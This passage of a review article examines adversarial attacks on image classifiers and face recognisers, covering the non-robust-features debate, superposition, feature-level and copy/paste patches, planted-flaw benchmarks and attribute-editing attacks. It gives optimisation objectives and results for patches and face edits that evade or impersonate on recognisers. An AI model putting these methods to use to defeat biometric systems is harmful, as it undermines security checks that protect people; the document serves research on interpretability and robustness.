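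The toaster patch fits this explanation, because it was made to work on five networks and against any background, and its pattern is the easiest of the three to recognise. One patch is not much evidence, but it suggests that a pattern made to work on many networks and many people could be easier to recognise than a hat sticker.

The choice of target also affects how much an attack can explain. Athalye and colleagues picked "rifle" at random as the target for their turtle, and the two have no natural connection. Even a complete explanation of this attack would mainly show how to force an error that rarely happens on its own. An operator would probably learn more from an attack involving two categories, or two people, that the system already tends to confuse.

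Finally, most of these studies set out to measure whether the attacks worked, not to explain the networks. The stated goal of *AdvHat* is a sticker that pushes the similarity below the decision threshold, and Brown and colleagues wanted to explore what an attacker can do when the change doesn't have to be faint. Success rates and similarity scores were enough for those purposes.

### Useful features that people cannot see

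Another, more basic reason may be that the classifiers had learned patterns that mean nothing to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that ordinary pictures contain such patterns and that they help a classifier find the right answer. Training rewards only correct answers, so it doesn't favor ears or a tail over these patterns.

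They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two categories, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

which means that its sign tends to agree with the label. It is robust if it stays useful after the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

In an invented example, the average of y · f(x) is 0.8 for one feature and 0.6 for another, so both are useful. The most damaging faint change lowers the first average by 0.3 and the second by 1.0. The first feature still helps, at 0.5, but the second drops to −0.4 and now points to the wrong category, so it is useful but non-robust. According to Ilyas and colleagues, an attack works by reversing such non-robust features.

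Their main evidence is an experiment with wrong labels:

1. Take a training picture, for example of a dog, and choose another category, for example "cat".
2. Change the picture faintly until an ordinary classifier answers "cat". A person still sees a dog.
3. Label the picture "cat".
4. Do the same with the whole training set, and train a new network on it.
5. Test the new network on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

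A person who learned from this training set would learn nonsense, but the network did much better. The table gives its accuracy on ordinary test pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, and from a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
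| Altered pictures, new label fixed for each category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing, although its numbers are the lowest. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns to match dog shapes to that label will get ordinary dogs wrong. The new network often got them right, so it must have learned a lot from the faint changes.

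This could also explain why attacks made on one network can fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The designs that learned more from these pictures were also fooled more often by attacks made on the original network, as one would expect if the networks use the same invisible features.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models depend on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They add that methods that make explanations look more natural hide some of what the model uses. If they are right, nobody can put everything a sticker does into words.

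### What the replies changed

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to comment and published six replies in August 2019. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both initially sceptical, each rebuilt the relabelling experiment and found that it worked. Goh also tested whether the faint changes might slightly strengthen visible features of the new category, which the network could then learn from. He found that this contributed a little when the new labels were random, but saw no sign of it when they were fixed.

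Another reply, by Eric Wallace, showed that a network can also learn from a different model's ordinary mistakes. In response, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that connects green backgrounds with frogs and therefore labels a picture of a horse "frog". A new network trained on that label learns the same connection, which helps it with real frogs. Since people can see a green background, learning from wrong labels doesn't by itself show that the useful features are invisible. In the relabelling experiment, that conclusion depends on the changes being faint.

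The most important objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He built attacks that exploit flaws in one particular network instead of features of the pictures. At each step, his method pushed the attacked network towards the wrong category and ten other networks towards the right one. The resulting images fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary attacks of the same strength fooled the new network 52.1% of the time.

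He then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed labels. A network trained on ordinary attacks reached 23.7% accuracy on normal pictures, while one trained on his attacks reached 2.5%, because it learned the visible shapes together with their wrong labels. This kind of attack contains no information about the pictures, so looking for a meaningful feature in it would be a waste of time.

Ilyas and his co-workers accepted the result. They replied that they had never claimed all attacks exploit useful features, only that repairing a network's flaws won't be enough as long as some attacks do. That is consistent with the original paper, which mentions other causes in a footnote, though its title suggests a stronger claim.

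Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, roughly separated attacks that exploit the flaws Nakkiran described from attacks that use the useful features Ilyas and colleagues described. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and checked whether each attack also changed the copies' combined answer. If it did, the attack probably used features of the pictures that all the copies had learned. Many of the weakest attacks exploited flaws specific to the attacked network, but most attacks used features once the attacker could make larger changes.

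The same study weakens another of the 2019 results. Ilyas and colleagues had tried to remove the non-robust features from a training set, and they reported that ordinary training on the resulting set gave a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the network classified only 2.0% of strongly attacked pictures correctly, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on attacks. They found that the training set still contained non-robust features. Separating the features people can see from those only networks use is evidently harder than the first paper suggested.

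In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question how useful the invisible features are. They built training sets that contained only robust or only non-robust features and tried several learning methods on them. The table gives each method's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small pictures, as a share of its accuracy with ordinary pictures.

| Way of learning | Robust features | Non-robust features |
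|---|---|---|
| From labelled pictures | 88% | 65% |
| By restoring noisy pictures, without labels | 86% | 14% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of learning, not a real part of what the pictures show. This conclusion matters less for the recognisers attacked with hats and patches than it might seem. They learned from photographs labelled with people's identities, so a shortcut that works for labelled training could still affect them.

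Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a different explanation, which starts from how a network stores features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if only a few are active at a time. The directions for these features then overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition, and activating one feature also activates others a little. If an attacker activates many features by small amounts δᵢ, and each overlaps with a target feature by εᵢ, the target feature changes by

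Σᵢ δᵢ · εᵢ

If an attack activates 50 features by 0.2 each, and each overlaps with the target feature by 0.1, the target's activation rises by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1. The target feature then looks fully active, although the picture doesn't contain what it represents. This would explain why the change looks like noise, since the 50 features have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. It would also explain the relabelling experiment, because the attack activates combinations of useful features.

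Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, makes networks easier to attack. They used toy networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. More superposition generally made these networks easier to attack, and training them on attacks reduced the superposition. In a real image network, they could test only the second effect, because nobody can yet adjust superposition there directly, and they had to measure it indirectly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links attacks to superposition, and notes that it is still unclear whether networks suppress the interference between overlapping features or use it.

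If Ilyas and colleagues are right, part of what the recogniser uses has no human description. If superposition is the main cause, the individual features inside the network may be understandable even though their mixture looks meaningless. It would then make more sense to study those features than the hat sticker.

### Do these explanations apply to patches?

The relabelling experiment and the replies with figures used digital pictures of objects, with small changes spread over the whole of each picture. None of them used faces, printed patterns or patches.

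Under this theory, whether a feature counts as robust depends on the changes the attacker may make. A feature that survives every faint change may still fail when someone covers part of the picture with a bold patch. A patch can therefore work through features that people see, and the theory doesn't imply that the patch must be unreadable to them. Engstrom and colleagues agree in their response that faint changes are only a very small part of the changes that models should withstand.

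The success rates in the toaster control are compatible with several explanations. The patch may contain useful features of toasters that people can't see, activate many unrelated features at once, or have stronger colours and edges than the photograph.

One of the new results has some relevance to printed patterns. Crawford and colleagues took attack images that had fooled a network and randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured them, as they had done with images during training. Ordinary attacks still worked in 95.1% of cases. Attacks built with Nakkiran's method, which exploits flaws of a single network, still worked in only 3.9%, and the network usually went back to the right answer.

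A physical attacker who averages over many simulated views selects for patterns that still work when the view changes. If the result carries over, printed patterns are unlikely to depend mainly on the fragile flaws of one network. The hat stickers also lowered the similarity on other recognisers, which also suggests this. These patterns may well contain information about what face recognisers have learned, but in a form that people can't read.

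A version of the relabelling experiment could test whether adversarial patches contain features of the target person's face. Researchers would compute many different patches that make other people pass for one person, label all the pictures with that person's name, and train a new recogniser on them without any real photographs of the person. The patches would have to differ, because otherwise the network could just memorise one pattern. If the new recogniser then identified the person's bare face, the patches would have to contain features of that face, though the experiment wouldn't show which ones.

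## Can a physical attack be built so that people can read it?

Casper, Nadeau and Kreiman (2021) tried to make patches that work on any picture, still work when printed and show something people can name. They later renamed their paper, *One Thing to Fool Them All*, to *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*. All its experiments attack ImageNet classifiers, so the results don't directly cover faces.

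### Changing numbers inside an image generator

A feature-level attack changes the numbers inside an image generator instead of individual pixels. GenAP, which makes eyeglass-shaped patches with a face generator, works on the same principle. Casper and colleagues used BigGAN, which generates images of the ImageNet categories. BigGAN builds a picture in layers, where the numbers in early layers represent broad features and those in later layers are closer to pixel colours. The attacker changes the numbers in one layer, and the remaining layers turn that change into part of the picture.

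The researchers made three kinds of attack this way:

- For a patch, the generator draws a small square picture, which the software pastes into a photograph. It covers a sixteenth of the photograph.
- For a region attack, the generator draws a whole scene while the attacker replaces a square block of numbers in one layer, so the change blends into the scene.
- For a generalised patch, the software compares the scene before and after a region attack and cuts out the tenth of the pixels that changed most. The result is a sticker with an irregular outline.

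The attacker needs the classifier's weights and looks for the change δ to the generator's numbers that minimises

E_{x, t, l} [ L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y) + R(A(x, δ, t, l)) ]

- x is a photograph, t a random transformation such as a blur or a rotation, and l a random location.
- A is the picture with the patch in it, and C is the attacked classifier.
- L is large when C gives the target category y a low probability.
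- R is a penalty on patches that look artificial or give the target away.

Apart from the generator and R, this is the same averaging that Brown and colleagues used for the toaster patch. The penalty is

R(a) = L_real[D(P(a))] + H[C′(P(a))] − L[C′(P(a)), y] + …

Here P cuts the patch out of the picture and resizes it. D is a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish real photographs from generated ones, and the first term is small when D classifies the patch as real. C′ is a second classifier, and H is the entropy of its output, which is small when C′ assigns most of the probability to one class. The third term rewards patches that C′ does not classify as the target. The dots stand for further penalties, including one on total variation.

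Suppose C′ has only two categories, crane and pufferfish, and the target is pufferfish. If C′ gives a patch 0.90 for crane and 0.10 for pufferfish, the entropy is 0.33 and the third term is log 0.10 = −2.30, so the sum is about −1.98. If C′ gives a patch 0.50 for each, the sum is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. The search minimises the sum, so it favours the patch that is clearly a crane. The attacker doesn't specify a crane, because the search settles on whichever disguise gives the lowest total.

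### What the printed patches did

In one of the printed tests, the researchers put a picture of an owl next to a pair of jeans. The classifier recognised the jeans alone with 98% confidence, and the picture alone as a great grey owl with 81%. When both were in the photograph, it classified the image as a loggerhead turtle with 93% confidence.

People can see that this patch shows an owl, but that doesn't explain why the classifier reports a turtle. The disguise terms make the patch look less like its target, so the owl is unlikely to be what causes the error. Casper and colleagues describe a similar problem with a patch that shows a crane and makes the classifier report a pufferfish. They could see that the patch's colours and markings also resembled a pufferfish. When the software shrinks the patch to paste it in, the fine detail of the crane may fade, making those markings more prominent.

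For the main test, the team made 100 disguised patches, chose the 10 that worked best in image files, and printed them. They photographed each one beside each of nine household objects: a backpack, a banana, a bath towel, a lemon, jeans, a spatula, sunglasses, toilet paper and a toaster. The classifier recognised every object when no patch was present. Over the 90 photographs with a patch, its confidence in the target category averaged 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318. A spread that large means the patches did almost nothing in some photographs and worked very well in others.

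Casper, Nadeau and Kreiman also report a control in *One Thing to Fool them All*, the January 2022 version of the same paper. They made another 100 patches pixel by pixel with Brown and colleagues' method, again printed the best 10, and got an average of 0.474 with a standard deviation of 0.423. The final version reports only the 0.312.

Readability may therefore have cost some strength, but ten patches of each kind are too few to be sure. The 90 photographs aren't 90 independent results, because each patch appears in nine of them. If all nine photographs of a patch told no more than one, the standard error of the difference would be

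√[ (0.318² + 0.423²) / 10 ] ≈ 0.17

which is about as large as the difference itself, 0.16. If the photographs were fully independent, it would be only 0.06. Casper and colleagues ran no significance test for this reason. They call the overall success comparable, though they accept that their patches may be less reliable in print.

The order was reversed in image files. The 2021 version compared 200 patches of each kind, and those from the generator fooled the classifier with higher average confidence than the pixel-based ones. Making the patches readable did not visibly weaken the attack there, so any loss of effectiveness seems to come from printing and photographing them.

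The evidence that people can read the patches is also weaker than it sounds. The team judged readability by the confidence of another network, Inception-v3, and by their own impressions, rather than by asking other people to rate the patches. The patches were also much less effective against a network that hadn't been used to make them. When the researchers computed 64 patches on a group of other networks and tested them on ResNet50, the best reached an average confidence of only about 0.25.

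### What the paper claims about earlier physical attacks

The January 2022 version of Casper and colleagues' paper lists seven earlier physical attacks, including the 2016 eyeglasses, the toaster patch, the turtle and *AdvHat*. Casper and colleagues write that, unlike these, their own attacks are "not only physically-realizable but also inconspicuous". They call a patch inconspicuous if people can recognise what it shows and it doesn't look like the target.

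This claim is narrower than saying that the earlier objects revealed nothing about the classifiers. The paper makes that kind of claim only about faint changes to image files.

Even the narrower claim is slightly overstated. Brown and colleagues had already disguised a patch as a peace sign, which Casper and colleagues acknowledge indirectly by describing their control patches as disguised by Brown's method. Casper and colleagues also cite a 2021 paper by Hu and colleagues on "naturalistic" physical patches for object detectors.

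The final version compares the new attack with earlier ones in a table, which lists *AdvHat* as targeted, universal and not transferable. *AdvHat* contradicts all three entries:

| Property | The table's entry for *AdvHat* | What *AdvHat* describes |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Yes | A dodging attack, with no chosen person to impersonate |
| Universal | Yes | An "input-aware" attack, with a separate sticker for each wearer |
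| Transferable | No | Lower similarity on other face recognisers too, although the effect is weaker |

The table's entry on transfer is the easiest to defend, since a lower similarity doesn't prove that the other recognisers failed to identify anyone. The table may use "universal" because Komkov and Petiushko say that one sticker works in different shooting conditions, but the word normally means that one pattern works on different inputs. These mistakes don't weaken the case for feature-level attacks. A sticker made for one person is further than the table suggests from an attack that people can read and that works on any picture.

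### A bee, a traffic light and a fly

To find out what the classifier had learned, Casper and colleagues removed the disguise terms, so the patches were free to look like whatever produces the target. They then went through these steps:

1. Choose two categories, here "bee" and "fly".
2. Compute patches, regions and generalised patches that make the classifier report pictures of bees as flies.
3. Look through the results for something that resembles a real object. In this case they contained colourful balls, which reminded the researchers of a traffic light.
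4. Paste an ordinary photograph of a traffic light into pictures of bees.
5. Check whether the classifier now reports a fly.

In the copy/paste test, the pasted photograph has no computed pattern, so a success can't come from hidden fine detail that a search produced. The test also requires someone to understand the error well enough to cause it with a new object. An interpretation that passes includes a description, a proposed cause and a correct prediction, which the explanations of the hat sticker and the toaster patch lacked.

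The next table gives three examples from the January 2022 version. The confidences are averages over six pictures each.

| Picture of | Pasted object | Reported as | Confidence in the wrong category before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | Traffic light | Fly | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Indian elephant | Something blue | African elephant | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Pufferfish | Butterfly wings | Lionfish | 0.02 | 0.46 |

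The six pictures are the ones, out of 50, in which confidence rose most. If the other 44 bee pictures hadn't changed, the average rise over the 50 would be (0.87 − 0.30) × 6/50, or about 0.07. The researchers also chose the objects by eye and allowed themselves up to ten natural pictures for each attack. The examples show that the predicted errors can happen, but not how often they do. Casper and colleagues call the evaluation a proof of concept.

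Another weakness of the bee example is that the classifier already gave the six original pictures an average of 30% for "fly", an obvious second guess for a bee. Covering part of the bee with any object might raise that figure. Pasting other objects of the same size into the same pictures would show how much of the rise is due to the traffic light. The pufferfish example is harder to explain this way, because the classifier's confidence in "lionfish" started near zero.

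Hidden patterns could still explain the result, though this explanation is weaker than it is for a computed patch. The network might respond to the traffic light's red disc, to round shapes on a dark background, or to the edges of the pasted rectangle. Someone could then correctly predict that adding a traffic light makes the network classify a bee as a fly, but be wrong about why. Pasting in plain coloured discs, or a traffic light without its colours, would narrow down which features cause the change.

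One comparison by Casper and colleagues does support the method. They also computed pictures that, for the network, are typical of a single category. The pictures for "fly" showed little that looked like a traffic light, and those for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant". Looking at the target category alone is therefore unlikely to have suggested these objects. The attack has an advantage because it searches for what makes the network classify a bee, in particular, as a fly.

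To show that the search depends on the starting picture, the final version adds patches meant to make traffic lights look like flies. These patches look different from the ones for bees. The paper doesn't claim that the matching copy/paste examples are attacks.

### Letting software choose the object

*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) introduces SNAFUE, a method that selects natural pictures automatically instead of by eye. SNAFUE first computes ten feature-level patches for a pair of categories. It runs these patches and about a quarter of a million natural pictures through the attacked network and records an embedding for each. It then selects the 300 natural pictures whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to that of any computed patch, excluding pictures that the network associates with the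 target category. Finally, it pastes these 300 pictures into 50 photographs and keeps the ten that most increase the network's confidence in the target category.

The software reproduced all nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that the researchers knew of, often with the same kinds of object. The nine exclude the traffic lights meant to pass for flies, which hadn't caused the intended error. The researchers then ran the software on two larger sets of categories. The first paired each ImageNet category with the five that the network most often confuses with it. In the second, they tried to make the network mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, because clothes usually appear with people and a car must not overlook a pedestrian.

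| | Categories that the network confuses | Clothing mistaken for traffic objects |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of categories | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural pictures pasted | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Pictures that worked at least half the time | 3,451 (6.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Pairs in which some picture worked at least once | 4,999 | 87 |

The last row is less impressive than it sounds, because one success was enough for each pair, out of ten pasted pictures and 50 photographs. The third row is more informative because it shows that thousands of ordinary pictures cause a predictable error between similar categories, but hardly any do between unlike ones.

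For comparison, the team cut pieces out of real pictures of the target category and screened them just as strictly. Of these, 10.4% worked at least half the time, so pasting in a piece of the target is somewhat more effective than pasting in what SNAFUE finds. This control doesn't show how much the computed patches contributed to the search. Measuring that would require screening 300 randomly chosen pictures in the same way.

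The clothing test provides the best evidence for hidden patterns. Most of the computed patches worked on more than half of the clothing photographs, while the natural pictures with the most similar embeddings almost never did. So the computed patches contained something that those pictures lacked. Someone who relied on a description of such a patch's visible subject would usually have predicted an error that doesn't happen.

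When the natural pictures do work, people can often describe the error in a few words. Cats make the network mistake envelopes for cartons, and young children make it mistake tandem bicycles for tricycles. Casper and colleagues attribute these errors to biases in the training photographs. They think black and white birds lead to "killer whale" and parallel lines to "spatula" for a different reason, presumably that the network represents two different things in the same way. These explanations are guesses, but anyone can check whether the errors recur with other pictures of the same things.

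### Flaws that the researchers planted

Nobody knows in advance the right explanation of an ordinary classifier's error, so in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted the errors themselves. They trained an ImageNet classifier on a few altered or wrongly labelled pictures until it had learned 12 false associations, then measured how well different tools help people find those associations.

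Four of the flaws are triggered by a small pasted patch, four by the style of the whole picture, and four by an object that occurs naturally in the scene. The classifier labels 95.8% of test pictures with a smiley as "bullfrog", but only 30.8% of those with a fork as "cicada". For the patches and styles, the team altered one training picture in 3,000. For the natural objects, they changed only labels, for example by marking pictures that contain a fork as "cicada". The classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points.

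The test compared seven existing methods that compute images to expose a flaw, including the feature-level attack and pixel-based patches like Brown and colleagues'. Casper and colleagues report that the feature-level attack did best on average over the 12 flaws. This is better evidence than the bee because the right answers were known and the pixel-based patches faced the same task. Both methods penalised total variation, which removes small jagged details, so the result supports the idea that the generator also makes a patch easier to read.

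The study also tested 16 tools that highlight which parts of a picture affect a network's answer. Even on pictures that contained the planted patch, most of the tools were little or no better at locating it than a simple program that traces edges. Shen and colleagues used a tool of this type to choose where to place their face stickers.

A planted flaw is easier to find than a natural one because networks tend to learn planted associations especially strongly. Casper and colleagues also warn that success on this benchmark is not sufficient proof that a tool is useful. A method that fails to reveal the smiley is probably of little use, but one that reveals it may still miss a weaker association that the network learned on its own.

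### Changing hair colour, glasses or age

For faces, it might be simpler to start from features that already have names. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) uses image generators with one control for each named attribute, such as eyeglasses or age. The software traces the classifier's error back through the generator and adjusts only these controls. The attacked network classifies faces as male or female but does not recognise individuals. It was right about 99.7% of ordinary test pictures.

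The table shows its accuracy on 500 altered pictures. For the last column, the researchers tried ten random settings of the same controls on each picture and kept the most damaging setting.

| What the attacker may change | Accuracy with computed settings | Accuracy with the worst of ten random settings |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 52% | 89% |
| Age | 35% | 96% |
| Nose shape | 14% | 90% |
| Age, chubbiness and pale skin | 1% | 81% |

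The network still got 89% of the faces right with the worst of ten random settings of the eyeglasses control, so "eyeglasses" alone doesn't explain the errors. The name identifies the control the attacker used, but the errors depend on its exact setting. Computed settings weren't always more effective than random ones, though. With another generator and five attributes, accuracy was 70% with computed settings and 33% with random ones.

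The study counts an answer as an error if it differs from the label of the original photograph. But a large change to the nose, skin and apparent age may change people's answers too, and then the network isn't clearly wrong.

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, attacked actual face recognisers and ran a comparison that shows more clearly how the named change to a picture can differ from what fools the recogniser. They used a generator called StarGAN to change one of 17 attributes, such as hair colour, expression or pale skin, in pictures of 1,280 people. The aim was impersonation, so the recogniser had to match the altered picture to another person.

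They tried two ways of moving between the original face and the changed one. One is a single slider for the attribute itself:

x* = G(x, α · c + (1 − α) · c_new)

G is the generator, x the photograph, c its present attributes and c_new the attributes after the change. With α = 1 the hair keeps its colour, with α = 0 it has the new one, and values in between give a mixture. The other way mixes the numbers inside the generator:

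f* = β ⊙ f + (1 − β) ⊙ f_new

Here f and f_new are the generator's internal numbers for the two versions of the face, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so each entry has its own weight in β. If an entry is 0.2 with black hair and 0.6 with blond hair, the attacker can choose any value between them, independently of the other entries.

Both methods start from the same two pictures, and people would describe the change in the same words. On a ResNet-101 recogniser, the single slider succeeded in 0.08% of cases, which would be one of the 1,280 faces, while the separate sliders succeeded in 100%. Both tests used a threshold at which the recogniser wrongly accepts one stranger in a thousand.

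This is in effect a copy/paste test of the explanation "changing the hair colour makes the recogniser take her for someone else". If that were right, a plain change of hair colour would be enough, but it almost never is. Qiu and colleagues suggest that working with the internal numbers gives the attacker more freedom. That freedom also allows an edit labelled as a change of hair colour to include a pattern that people have no name for.

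The altered faces didn't look perfectly natural either. When people in an online study chose which pictures looked reasonable, they picked the *SemanticAdv* pictures in 39% of trials and pictures from a standard pixel-based attack in 30%. Chance would be about 50%.

The named attribute may still matter somewhat. With a stricter threshold, attacks through pale skin or eyeglasses succeeded more often than attacks through arched eyebrows or a slightly open mouth, whose success rates fell below 50%. Qiu and colleagues infer that the recognisers are more robust to changes in local shape than to changes in colour. Another possible reason is that a change of skin tone covers the whole face, so the attacker can alter more of the image. The result does not support the hat sticker's makers' view that eyebrows are an especially effective way to fool a recogniser, although a digital impersonation is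 a very different attack from a physical sticker.

As with GenAP, changes made through a generator transferred better than pixel-based ones. *SemanticAdv* succeeded against Face++ in 68% of cases without sending it any test queries, compared with 37% for the standard pixel-based attack. Changing the attribute first and then running the pixel-based attack succeeded in 47%. This suggests that recognisers share some of the weaknesses the generator finds, but the results don't show how to describe those weaknesses in words.

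### Readable objects that people have worn

Both attribute studies edited image files without physically changing anyone's appearance. People can partly read several of the worn objects that other groups have tested on face recognisers.

People can describe what the printed GenAP eyeglass frames show, but they can't tell which part of the picture misled the recognisers. In one study that Albert and colleagues reviewed, five people wore glasses that triggered a flaw the researchers had planted in the network during training, as with the fork and the cicada. The cause of the error can be identified in that case only because the researchers planted it.

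The painted chevrons in the 2026 study *Adversarial Camouflage* are unusually easy to describe and reproduce. But a reader can't tell from a description which feature of a face they disturb, or whether a striped scarf would have a similar effect.

In 2026, Petrelli and colleagues started from human ideas for disguises instead of computed attacks. Each idea they tested is a prediction about what will confuse the system, so comparing the 31 that failed with those that succeeded might reveal which features matter.

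None of these tests involved replacing a feature from a computed attack on a face recogniser with an ordinary object and having someone wear the object. Such a test seems feasible, but it would be harder than with the bee. Copy/paste attacks rarely work between unlike categories, and the infrared cap worked best on targets who resembled the wearer, so an impersonation test would probably have to start with two people whom the recogniser already tends to confuse.

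The search for a matching object would also need to change. SNAFUE compares the embedding of a computed patch with the embeddings of natural pictures, which suits a network trained on a thousand kinds of object. A face recogniser has learned only faces, so its embedding of a scarf or a brooch on its own may mean little. The software would have to draw each object onto the wearer's face and compare the resulting embeddings. Repeating this for every object and every wearer would take far more computation.
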